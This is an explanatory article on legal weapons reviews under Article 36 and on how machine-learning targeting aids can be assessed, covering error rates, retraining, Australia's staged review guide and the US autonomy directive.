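# Can legal weapons reviews assess machine-learning targeting aids before they are fielded?

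## What a legal weapons review is, and what a learned targeting aid does

A legal review is a state's check on whether using a new weapon would break international law, made before the state uses it. Most states must carry out this check under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of international armed conflicts, so lawyers also call it an Article 36 review. Armed forces now use learned targeting aids, which are machine-learning components that help find, identify, track, recommend or hit a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva-based humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, notes in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* that such software may control a whole robotic system or a single function, such as navigation or targeting.

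Legal weapons reviews are hard to apply to learned targeting aids because a reviewer approves a weapon in advance, on the evidence of trials, while a learned system's behaviour depends on what its sensors detect later. No trial can include every street, season, vehicle and disguise. A shell will burst over a town in much the same way as it did on a test range, but software that tells tanks from buses well in one country may do it badly in another, even if its code hasn't changed. Whether a review can still be useful depends on what the law requires of the reviewer and on how these systems fail.

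### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances", breach the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that state. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), which the ICRC published to help states set up their review procedures, traces the idea to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. The parties to that declaration renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams and reserved the right to reach an understanding about future improvements in weaponry. They had a joint decision in mind, whereas Article 36 leaves each state to judge its own weapons.

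More than 170 states are party to the Protocol (Buchan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*). The Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan have signed but not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey are also not parties.

Lawand and colleagues argue that the duty to review weapons also binds states outside the Protocol, because a state that may not use illegal weapons has to find out whether its weapons are legal. The United States, which set up a formal review procedure in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed, reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states. Buchan finds the customary argument hard to sustain when fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. But every state must "respect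 and ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict, and in Buchan's view that already requires some check before a weapon is fielded. This check is narrower than an Article 36 review. States can leave it until just before adoption, and it covers only the law of armed conflict, while Article 36 also covers human rights law and environmental law.

The treaty does not specify a review procedure. The factsheet *Legal Review of New Weapons* gives the ICRC's reading that each party needs at least a permanent, formal procedure that is mandatory for all arms development or procurement. Jevglevskaja (2021) concludes in *Interpretation of Article 36* that the law does not require a standing body, though states that regularly develop or buy weapons must have some coherent national approach. Buchan would accept an ad hoc committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser,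 but doubts that a commander could review AI-enabled technology, because that takes engineers whom a unit in the field may be unable to consult. There is more agreement that a state buying a weapon must make its own assessment and cannot rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another state's review.

### The reviewer's steps

The reviewer first decides whether the duty to review applies. The duty covers weapons and the parts a weapon needs in order to attack. According to Buchan, the Netherlands and Switzerland hold that the review of a missile system must include a targeting sensor installed as part of it. The duty also covers means of warfare, which are equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Lawyers dispute how far that category extends to software that only recommends targets.

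The item must also be new. A weapon that a state acquires for the first time is new to that state, however old the design. An existing weapon becomes new again after a material change, meaning one large enough to require another review. According to Buchan, making an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel needs no second review, but altering defensive cyber software so that it pursues an attacker into the attacker's own networks does need one. Retraining a target recogniser on fresh images is harder to classify, because the device looks the same and serves the same purpose but may now pick out different objects. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls for a new review of an autonomous weapon whenever a change in functioning, for example through machine learning, affects how it selects or engages targets.

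Reviewers next check whether a specific rule bans the weapon. Customary law and treaties outlaw poison, biological and chemical weapons, bullets that flatten easily in the body, and lasers designed to blind. Other conventions ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions for the states that have joined them. None of these bans is aimed at learned software, so for a learned targeting aid, this step mostly means checking the munition the aid is used with.

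If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to the general rules. Most of the difficulty in reviewing learned systems comes from applying these rules, and five of them matter most.

- **Distinction** requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Combatants gain it when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.
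- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- **Precautions** oblige those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm down, and to call the attack off if the target turns out to be the wrong one.
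- **The ban on indiscriminate weapons** covers any weapon that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires.
- **The ban on unnecessary suffering** covers weapons whose nature is to injure combatants more than the military purpose can justify.

A reviewer can apply the two bans in advance, because they concern the weapon itself. Evidence about unnecessary suffering comes from wound sizes, likely death rates and whether doctors can treat the injuries. A learned aid changes where a weapon strikes but not the wound it causes, so this ban will seldom decide whether the aid passes review. The ban on indiscriminate weapons applies much more directly to learned aids. In the ICRC's reading, an autonomous weapon passes only if its users can employ it lawfully in all normal or expected circumstances. A system fails if its user cannot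 understand, predict or explain its output, because using it amounts to "blind firing".

Whether an attack complies with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions depends on its circumstances. For example, an autonomous weapon that strikes a certain type of military troop carrier may be lawful to switch on over an empty desert. But the ICRC argues that switching on the same weapon where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack. Proportionality varies even more, because the number of people near a target and the military value of destroying it can both change within hours.

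No reviewer can make such judgements years ahead, but the review still has to consider the three rules. Lawand and colleagues say the reviewer should ask whether the weapon could be used lawfully in certain foreseeable situations and under certain conditions. Their example is a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which a commander could hardly use against a target in a crowded area without breaking the law. For weapons that no existing rule covers, their guide offers the Martens clause as a last resort. This treaty provision appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Buchan thinks state practice supports using the clause only to help interpret other rules.

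A legal review covers the weapon's normal or expected use. A state need not analyse every possible misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon. The expected use matters a great deal for a learned system because it also determines which terrain, weather and surroundings the test results have to represent. A few well-chosen trials may be enough for a recogniser that a ministry expects to use by day over open farmland, but it is hard to see what set of trials would be enough for one it expects to use anywhere.

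In the last step, the reviewer decides whether to approve the weapon. Because Article 36 refers to "some or all circumstances", the reviewer can also demand modifications or approve the weapon with conditions of use, which then go into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects its own targets. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that restricts the vehicle to the conditions in which it was accurate. For AI-enabled systems in general, Buchan suggests limits such as defensive use only, stable and predictable environments, or direct human control at all times, and refusal if none of these is adequate. Such conditions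 can guard only against weaknesses found in the trials.

The evidence therefore matters as much as the law. The ICRC's guide tells reviewers to look at the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, recommends giving them the power to order tests, and calls for a new review when new evidence about performance appears, including after purchase. Its examples of what to measure, failure rates and the sensitivity of unexploded ordnance, suit munitions, but a learned recogniser fails in other ways.

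### From image to decision

A learned targeting aid might have to identify a large vehicle half hidden under trees in a drone's photograph. To build the aid, developers assemble training data, which consists of thousands of images in which people have labelled the tanks, trucks and buses. A training program runs these images through a network of adjustable numbers and changes the numbers until the network's answers match the labels as closely as possible. Nobody writes down what a tank looks like, so the finished recogniser relies on whatever patterns happened to separate tanks from everything else in those images. These may include the shape of the turret or the mud that surrounded most of the tanks.

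The new image goes through the same network, which puts a box around the vehicle and attaches a score, say 0.83 for "tank" on a scale from 0 to 1. The score indicates how strongly the image matches the learned patterns. Nobody should read it as an 83 per cent chance that the vehicle is a tank unless someone has checked it against real outcomes. Developers or users choose the threshold a score must meet for the vehicle to appear as a cue, typically an outline on the operator's screen. At a threshold of 0.7, this vehicle is outlined. At 0.9, no cue would appear and the operator would see only trees. The operator studies the picture, perhaps along with other intelligence, and an authorised human decides whether to attack.

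A correct cue does not settle whether an attack would be lawful, since the crew of a real tank may be surrendering. Tanks are also easier to judge than buses or houses, because a tank is a military objective by nature, while a bus or a house becomes one only through how the enemy uses it or intends to use it. The ICRC warns that such judgements depend on contextual details that a generalised target profile captures badly.

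The recogniser can make two kinds of error. It raises a false alarm when it marks something that is not a target, and it makes a missed detection when it leaves a real target unmarked. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly marks. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

Operators care most about a third figure, precision, which is the share of marked objects that are targets. Precision depends on the surroundings as well as the software. Suppose a recogniser misses one tank in ten and has a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. In an armoured force where 500 of 1,000 vehicles are tanks, it marks 450 tanks and 10 other vehicles, a precision of about 98 per cent. Near a town where 10 of 1,000 vehicles are tanks, it marks 9 tanks and about 20 other vehicles, so precision drops to about 31 per cent even though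 the error rates are the same. A reviewer who saw only the first result would have little idea how often the recogniser's marks would be wrong near the town.

That calculation assumes fixed error rates, but in practice they change too. They can change because of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data developers used to train and test a system and the data it encounters in use. A new country, snow, a different camera or an unfamiliar model of truck can cause it. Buchan points out that training data may be incomplete, synthetic or biased, and that systems may then act unpredictably in new environments. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network gives the answers it does, and without an explanation, a good test record may reflect "more luck than judgement".

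In war, an opponent also has good reason to cause distribution shift on purpose. Buchan describes attackers who alter a school bus's appearance so that a system classifies it as a military transport. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

All this can happen even if the software stays as the reviewer approved it. Some systems could also keep learning in use, so they would no longer be the version the reviewer approved. The ICRC considers that autonomous weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature if their functioning can change in unforeseen ways after an attack has begun.

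### Three kinds of system

Systems differ in what they do after the recogniser has marked something. A fire-control aid controls the aim, the timing of the shot or the last stretch of flight. A drone pilot might choose a vehicle on the screen, then let the software hold the lock and guide the drone in. The human has chosen the target, but the software can still lose it and hit whatever is next to it.

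A target-recommendation system proposes people or objects to attack and leaves the attack to humans. Gospel, which Israel used in the war with Hamas that began in 2023, combines data to suggest buildings and other structures as military objectives. According to Buchan, human analysts vet the suggestions and senior intelligence officers make the final targeting decisions.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Buchan's example is Israel's Iron Dome air defence system, which identifies incoming rockets and mortar rounds, predicts whether they will hit populated areas, decides whether to engage and adjusts the interceptor in flight. Because nothing interrupts the process from identification to engagement, Buchan would review it all as one weapon system.

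A weapon can be autonomous without learned software, as landmines are under the ICRC's definition. The same paper excludes decision-support tools such as Gospel, and systems that are autonomous only in functions such as locking on to a chosen target. Its strict conclusions about unpredictable weapons therefore do not automatically apply to target-recommendation systems or fire-control aids, even those that use the same recogniser as an autonomous weapon. Normal use of a target-recommendation system includes an analyst who checks each cue. A review of the software alone would leave out this analyst, who is supposed to catch false alarms, and the time available to check each cue.

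## Australia: a published guide that reviews a weapon in stages

Australia reviews the legality of machine-learning systems in stages, from the first design work through their years in service. The Australian Defence Force sets out this approach in *Australia's Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means or Methods of Warfare*, dated 10 April 2024. The guide's section on autonomous weapons follows the work of Damian Copeland, a colonel who was the force's director of operations and international law at the time. Copeland has carried out legal reviews for more than 15 years, according to Australian Defence Magazine. He developed the method in a doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, when no state had disclosed how it reviewed such weapons.

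### What the guide contains

The guide has three parts, which Copeland describes in *A Functional Approach* (2024), an article for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, the US military academy. Part I defines terms, outlines the process and sets out the responsibilities of those involved. Part II explains the traditional steps to the legal officers who carry out reviews. Part III adds analysis for "new and emerging technology", including autonomous weapons. The force planned to try this analysis for 12 to 24 months, so the trial should have ended by early 2026. The wording of Part III seems broad enough to include a fire-control aid that follows a target a human has chosen, although Copeland designed the analysis with autonomous weapons in mind.

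An older internal policy, which the Australian Department of Defence released after a freedom-of-information request, requires staff to involve the department's lawyers in any decision to study, develop, adopt or acquire a new or "materially modified" weapon. Contractors must do the same if their contracts require it. The duty applies at every formal decision gate, where a project needs permission to continue, and the weapon may not enter service until lawyers have reviewed it.

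Copeland's book *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists three possible outcomes of a review: the weapon may be lawful in its normal or expected use, lawful with limits on how forces use it, or unlawful in all circumstances. For the second outcome, reviewers following the Australian guide declare the weapon "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations" (quoted in Buchan). Most machine-learning targeting aids that pass will probably fall into this second category, because their accuracy depends so much on their surroundings.

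### Why Copeland added a step

Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, took the method in the ICRC's guide as the traditional one and asked whether it was enough for autonomous weapons. In his thesis, Copeland concludes that it is not, because it does not examine in detail the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions that govern attacks. He says a reviewer normally checks that a weapon is lawful in itself and can be used lawfully, then leaves its use to commanders. This works for a rifle, since the soldier who fires it picks the target, but it works less well if software picks the target, because nobody may be able to apply the rules after the weapon is switched on.

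Copeland therefore adds a "functional review" of the software. The reviewer identifies each function that the rules on attacks govern, such as recognising a military vehicle, and leaves out the others, which would normally include navigation. For each function, the reviewer works out which rules apply, what standard of compliance they require and where the system will operate. Engineers then supply technical and performance data, and the reviewer assesses the legal risk in each setting. Finally, the reviewer decides how much human control the system needs, confirms who is responsible for what, and notes any unreliable, unpredictable or unexplained behaviour that creates a legal risk. A state can do this review before the traditional steps, or after them if it is adding AI to a weapon it already has.

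The standard of compliance is the hardest of these to settle. The criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia judged human attackers by whether they had a "reasonable belief" that the target was lawful, and at least two states have written "reasonable certainty" into their rules of engagement. Neither phrase translates into an error rate. A reviewer could ask for performance at least as good as a trained human operator's, but that would require testing human operators in the same trials, with the same sensors and time pressure. Copeland's book treats the required standard as an open question of interpretation, along with whether the reviewer may presume that forces will use the weapon lawfully. If so, the reviewer can approve a system that is safe only when its operators are careful.

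### One vehicle, from design to service

Copeland divides a weapon's review into an informative stage during early design, a determinative stage before use in armed conflict, and a governance stage while the weapon is in service. A convenient test case is Buchan's example of an armed unmanned vehicle that was accurate only at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather. Buchan cites a 2023 article by Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders for the example.

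In the informative stage, lawyers tell the designers which legal obligations the vehicle will have to meet. One is that it must not fire on soldiers who are surrendering. For engineers, this means collecting images of people surrendering in different ways, training the recogniser to detect them and making the gun hold fire when it does. The lawyers need the engineers to describe plainly what the vehicle should do, where forces expect to use it and what the training data will contain. A gap in the data, such as showing only soldiers in one army's uniform, is easiest to fix at this stage. Copeland also runs Lawful by Design, an initiative to make legal requirements part of the design from the start. One of its aims, according to Australian Defence Magazine, is for procurement agencies to demand evidence of legal compliance when companies bid for a contract.

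At the determinative stage, the reviewer decides whether the vehicle is lawful. The traditional steps cover the gun and its ammunition, which are unlikely to cause difficulty. For the software, Copeland wants tests in realistic scenarios that match the expected use and vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation. The engineers need to report the results for each scenario separately, because an average can hide poor performance in some of them. Suppose the vehicle classifies 95 per cent of people correctly in easy conditions and 70 per cent in hard ones. If nine-tenths of the trials took place in easy conditions, the average would be 92.5 per cent, and a reviewer who saw only that figure would have no reason to restrict the vehicle.

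Even separate results can leave gaps. Speed, ground and weather, with just two settings each, make eight combinations, and Buchan describes results for only two. There is no figure, for example, for driving slowly over rough ground in rain. The reviewer must order more trials or forbid the other six combinations. Real conditions also vary by degree, and there are more of them, including light, dust, the enemy's clothing and the number of civilians nearby. Trials can only sample these conditions, so the lawyer as well as the engineer needs to know how much accuracy recognisers lose outside the conditions they were trained in.

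Once the vehicle is in service, the governance stage monitors whether its use remains lawful. Copeland's article gives less detail on this stage, but the reviewer would at least need records of each software version, what the vehicle fired at and the conditions at the time. Errors are harder to count in war than on a test range. After a strike, nobody may be able to establish whether a person was carrying a rifle or a shovel, and a unit under fire will rarely go and look. A low number of reported mistakes is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than a low error rate in trials, where the testers know what every object is.

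### Could a commander apply the conditions?

Buchan's proposed checklist for the vehicle reflects a view of the legal review as a "dyadic process" involving the reviewer and the commander. Compliance with the rules on attacks depends on the reviewer's understanding of the system and its test results, and on the commander's knowledge of the battlefield. The reviewer therefore gives the commander legal limits and guidance to apply to a particular attack.

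Whether this works depends on how the reviewer words the conditions. A speed limit is easy to follow, and engineers can build it into the vehicle so that the gun locks above 15 kilometres an hour. "Good weather" needs a definition, such as a minimum distance at which the camera can see clearly. "Stable ground" is harder still to apply, because the commander may have only a map and the vehicle may cross a ploughed field on its way to the target. If conditions get worse after launch, the checklist helps only if an operator can still stop the vehicle or the vehicle stops by itself.

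Some conditions leave the difficult judgement with the commander. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders suggest that a review of a mortar might forbid its use against targets among civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk to them. Commanders already have to make that comparison under the rule of proportionality, so the condition is a reminder and adds no information about the mortar. Buchan, citing their article, proposes that reviewers restrict autonomous incendiary weapons to unoccupied structures and vehicles. This condition is more specific, but somebody still has to find out whether the target is empty.

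A useful condition for a learned aid would give the commander information that only the trials could reveal. For example, the trials might show that the recogniser confuses ambulances with troop carriers at dusk, or that most of its marks are false where military vehicles are rare. The commander could then wait for daylight or require a second source of intelligence. The condition also has to reach the people who launch the attack in time for them to apply it. A warning that appears only in a long approval document would do little for a platoon that receives the vehicle in the middle of a battle.

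According to the meeting report that Buchan quotes, participants at a 2023 expert meeting in Sydney also wanted users and their legal advisers to understand the conditions for which reviewers had approved an autonomous weapon, including the type of operation, the command arrangements and the threat. With that information, they can tell whether a new situation calls for another review or only for legal advice on the spot. Australian units may still lack procedures to accompany this information. Formal doctrine does not yet provide any for algorithmic targeting, but an article in The Cove, an Australian Army professional-development site, offers units five drafts.

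Commanders also have to send information to reviewers. If a unit finds that the vehicle performs badly in snow, the reviewer should change the conditions for every other unit that has one. Buchan writes mainly about what reviewers can tell commanders. Commanders could report back during Copeland's governance stage, provided that units have a quick way to send reports and someone at headquarters reads them.

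### What the Sydney meetings settled

Australia has also tried to develop common practice with other states. Its defence force held the first expert meeting on the legal review of autonomous weapons in Sydney from 28 to 30 March 2023. Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski describe the preparations in the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024). The organisers started with an analysis of submissions by states and some other participants to the UN talks on autonomous weapons between 2013 and 2023, which showed that views on legal reviews had barely developed in that time. The analysis produced 18 points for discussion, which the meeting refined and expanded into 30 "elements of possible good practice" with input from officials, academics and industry.

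These elements are voluntary, and Sanders and Cavdarski call the list "still nascent". Participants at the meeting raised but did not resolve how far a review should reach when only some functions of a larger system are autonomous, how much information about the setting a reviewer needs, and where a legal review ends and everyday legal advice to commanders begins. They also left open which modifications require another review, the question that matters most for learned systems.

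Copeland chaired a second meeting in Sydney from 16 to 18 April 2024, days after the date on the Australian guide. Experts came from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) lists eight themes from the discussion, including shared definitions, the security of the systems, the role of industry, and the difference between legal review as a process and as an outcome. That difference is important to the Australian approach. The meeting left further work on good practice to a separate document. The paper describes the participants as a community of "like-minded States", so any agreement among them is weak evidence of what other military powers would accept.

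The Australian government and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security convened a third meeting in Geneva on 10 and 11 March 2025. The meeting's report, *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), covers presentations on national practice and work by the ICRC, civil society and academics to support it. Outside that series, the ICRC took up a related problem in Kyiv on 15 April 2026, where legal advisers, soldiers and engineers discussed how to review weapons that are no longer developed and modified in one central place. The discussion included AI-enabled decision-support tools, according to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development, Acquisition, Deployment*, a notice from HLS PILAC, a Harvard Law School programme on armed conflict.

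### When a changed system needs another review

The Australian guide extends the review of an autonomous weapon "from its inception, through acquisition and during its in-service use". Buchan rejects this view, citing the passage and the 2023 article by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders as examples of it. Buchan thinks that only a material change makes an existing weapon new, and therefore that the treaty allows states to keep checking their weapons but does not require continuous review. Buchan also accepts that a change in a state's legal obligations can trigger a new review. For example, a state that joined a future treaty on autonomous weapons would have to review its existing ones again.

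The two sides may be closer than they seem. The older Australian policy also makes review compulsory for weapons that are new or "materially modified", which is almost Buchan's test. Copeland adds a duty to keep monitoring the weapon between formal reviews, which is useful for a learned system because nobody can tell from the outside that a change was material. Buchan's examples, the lighter drone and the cyber software that pursues attackers, are easy to classify from a description, but a retrained recogniser has the same description as before.

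In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough give a realistic reason for frequent retraining. In a scenario from a 2025 symposium, an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the recognition software no longer identifies them as tanks. The army updates the software, and the enemy tries something else. McKee and Colclough expect that forces may need such updates within hours, and ask at what point retraining a lawful system on new enemy tactics requires a new legal review.

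Suppose an army retrains its recogniser every month, and this month's update adds pictures of tanks with tyres on them. The version that lawyers reviewed missed 10 per cent of tanks and had a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. The new version misses 5 per cent, but its false alarm rate has risen to 4 per cent because it now marks some farm vehicles as tanks.

| | Reviewed version | Retrained version |
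|---|---|---|
| Tanks missed | 10% | 5% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 4% |
| Correct answers on a test set of 500 tanks and 500 other vehicles | 94% | 95.5% |
| Precision near a town with 10 tanks and 990 other vehicles | about 31% | about 19% |

The update looks like an improvement on the test set, and an engineer could honestly report it as one. But near the town, about four in every five marked vehicles would now be something other than a tank. Under Buchan's test, this could well be a material change, since it makes distinction harder in a place where the army expects to use the system. The army would know that only if it had tested the new version under those conditions. Engineers would therefore still need to test the system every month, even though Buchan's rule doesn't require lawyers to review it that often.

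An army also has to compare each updated version with the one that passed the review. If the false alarm rate rose by 0.2 percentage points a month, no single update would look material, but after a year the rate would have gone from 2 to 4.4 per cent. An army that compared each version only with the previous one could miss this increase.

Review throughout the system's life would catch such drift, but a full legal review every month would be hard to keep up. If each review took six weeks, the army would replace each version before its review ended. Lawyers could instead approve a set of limits in advance, such as a maximum false alarm rate in each expected setting. Engineers would test every update against those limits, and only an update that broke one, or that extended the system to new targets or terrain, would go back to the lawyers. McKee and Colclough suggest something similar for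 the US Army, with one overarching review of the base system and lawyers in the theatre of war empowered to review modifications. Engineers would need new test images from time to time, because developers who train against the same test for a year may produce software that performs well mainly on that test.

The ICRC's stricter rule for autonomous weapons would again require a monthly legal review if read literally, because almost any retraining of a recogniser could affect how the weapon selects targets. Approved limits might satisfy the ICRC's concern if a lawyer signed off on each result, but they would not easily fit the rule's wording.

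A recogniser that army engineers retrain at a base and then freeze is easier to review, because they can test each version before anyone uses it. Other systems could keep learning in the field. Many lawyers and engineers favour reviewing these periodically after deployment, but others accept such reviews only within limits, because Article 36 exists to prevent unlawful weapons from being used in the first place. If a system changes on the 2nd of the month and reviewers examine it on the 30th, it may have selected targets for four weeks in a way that nobody had reviewed.

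On this stricter view, each review has to cover the system's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. Engineers would have to limit what the system can learn to make that possible. A gun that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle is improving at an approved task, and needs no new review as long as the risk to civilians does not rise. If it learns to fire at targets closer to civilians than the reviewer allowed, it has gone beyond the approval, even if it now hits more of its targets.

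For the monthly recogniser, the difference is whether anyone can set limits in advance on what it learns in a month. Test results for a frozen version describe the software that soldiers will use. If the recogniser keeps learning in the field, the engineers must show that no plausible sequence of sights, or deliberate deception by the enemy, could push its errors past the approved limits before the next review. That is much harder than getting a good test score, and harder still with many vehicles. A hundred vehicles that each learn from their own surroundings could become a hundred different systems by the end of the month, and the reviewers would have to reach all of them in the middle of a war.

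## The United States: legal review alongside a separate testing regime

Australia's guide covers both the law and the software, but in the United States, lawyers in each armed service judge whether a weapon is lawful, and separate test organisations measure how well it works. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both kinds of work for weapons with autonomous functions. It is a rewrite of a policy first issued in 2012.

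### Why the country reviews weapons, and who signs

The United States did not ratify Additional Protocol I, for reasons that had little to do with weapons reviews. President Reagan declined to send the treaty to the Senate in 1987, mainly because he thought it would protect irregular fighters who hide among civilians. By then the Pentagon had been reviewing weapons for more than a decade. It had good reason to continue, since the rules on distinction and unnecessary suffering bind US forces even without the treaty, and a legal problem is cheaper to fix before a contract is signed than afterward.

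Because legal review is required by the department's own policy, the department can rewrite the rules, grant exceptions and decide what counts as a weapon, a term it defines narrowly. Another government could accuse the United States of using an unlawful weapon, but not of breaching Article 36 by skipping a review.

Each service's senior uniformed lawyer, the Judge Advocate General, is responsible for the review, but a specialist in international law on that officer's staff usually conducts and signs it. The Navy's lawyers also review weapons for the Marine Corps. The reviewer therefore works for the service that wants the weapon, though not for the office that is developing it. For autonomous weapons that need approval from senior Pentagon officials, the department's General Counsel, its top civilian lawyer, also takes part.

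### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out before the rewrite that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon uses force, but it does not define "appropriate".

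Its definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the one used so far. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may still find and track potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank them, time the shot and guide a munition in the final stage of flight. Most fire-control aids therefore count as parts of semi-autonomous weapons.

An operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not qualify. A drone that an operator sends against one column is semi-autonomous. Even with identical recognition software, the same drone is autonomous if its orders are to attack any tank of a given model within ten kilometres.

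The directive does not cover cyber tools, mines, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it also does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, although the agency has played an active part in US drone strikes.

### From the first legal review to fielding

For the drone that searches ten kilometres of ground for a certain model of tank, lawyers complete a preliminary legal review before formal development begins. Three officials then decide whether the project may go ahead: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer. While testing is still only planned, they must verify that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that the drone will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else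 stop or ask an operator for more input.

Engineers then check whether they built the system to its specification (verification) and whether that specification suits the job (validation). The drone also undergoes developmental tests for technical faults and operational tests in which its intended users try it under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense requires these tests to include adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. For a tank recogniser, that should mean nets, decoys and tyres on the hull. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software using new data.

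Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary on the panel. The three officials check that the tests assessed performance under realistic conditions, that operators understand the controls, and that someone will monitor changes in the drone's surroundings, its data and how forces use it. A full legal review must also be complete.

The directive sets no maximum error rate or any other numerical threshold. It requires developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. The under secretary for research oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Copeland's question about what standard the law requires the software to meet is equally unresolved in the United States.

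Many weapons can skip the senior approval. Apart from all semi-autonomous weapons, the exemptions cover:

- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only equipment
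- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

These exemptions remove only the requirement for senior approval. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive that requirement in cases of urgent military need. The general duties to test and to conduct a legal review still apply under a waiver, because they appear outside the section it covers.

| Weapon | Legal review | Testing | Senior approval |
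|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Required | Required | Not required |
| Autonomous, exempt use | Required | Required | Not required |
| Other autonomous | Required | Required | Before development and again before fielding |
| Other autonomous, with urgent waiver | Required | Required | Waived |

The directive also partly settles which changes require another review, a question the Sydney meetings left open. Any change made after the first operational tests requires appropriate retesting. Lawyers must review an intended "modification". The senior officials review an approved weapon again only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval.

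The army that retrains its recogniser every month would therefore have to retest every version. It is less clear whether lawyers would see every version, because the directive does not define "modification". The retesting is also meant only to check that critical safety features have not got worse. An updated recogniser could keep these features, such as the operator's ability to abort, and still mistake farm vehicles for tanks twice as often. Testers would have to check for such errors separately, under the directive's broader duty to monitor whether a system still avoids unintended engagements.

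The 2023 rewrite mainly made these steps easier to follow. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to support the senior officials, but set no major new limits on development.

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* on 5 June 2026, giving the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requiring it to review the directive annually after that. In late July, Tan (2026) still treated the update as pending in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* and argued for tighter definitions within the existing structure. The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

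### What the lawyer receives from the testers

The directive does not list the evidence a lawyer needs, but a 2011 Air Force instruction, *Legal Reviews of Weapons and Cyber Capabilities*, required programme staff to send the lawyers a description of the weapon, its intended use and its expected effects, along with any tests, computer models and laboratory studies that helped to predict those effects. Such a file might describe blast and fragments for a bomb, while a lawyer reviewing a learned targeting aid would need error rates for each kind of terrain and target, the number of trials behind each rate, and a list of untested conditions.

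Before fielding, the senior officials verify that both the tests and the legal review are complete, but no clause requires the lawyer to have seen the final test results. A lawyer could sign in March based on January's software, and the testers could finish in June with a retrained version. Both requirements would then appear complete, even though no lawyer had considered the version about to be fielded.

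The working group could catch this mismatch because it includes representatives of the General Counsel and the Pentagon's operational test office. But its main job is to support senior approval, so it may never see a semi-autonomous drone with learned guidance unless a service asks for advice. In that case, the lawyer and the testers would have to find the mismatch themselves.

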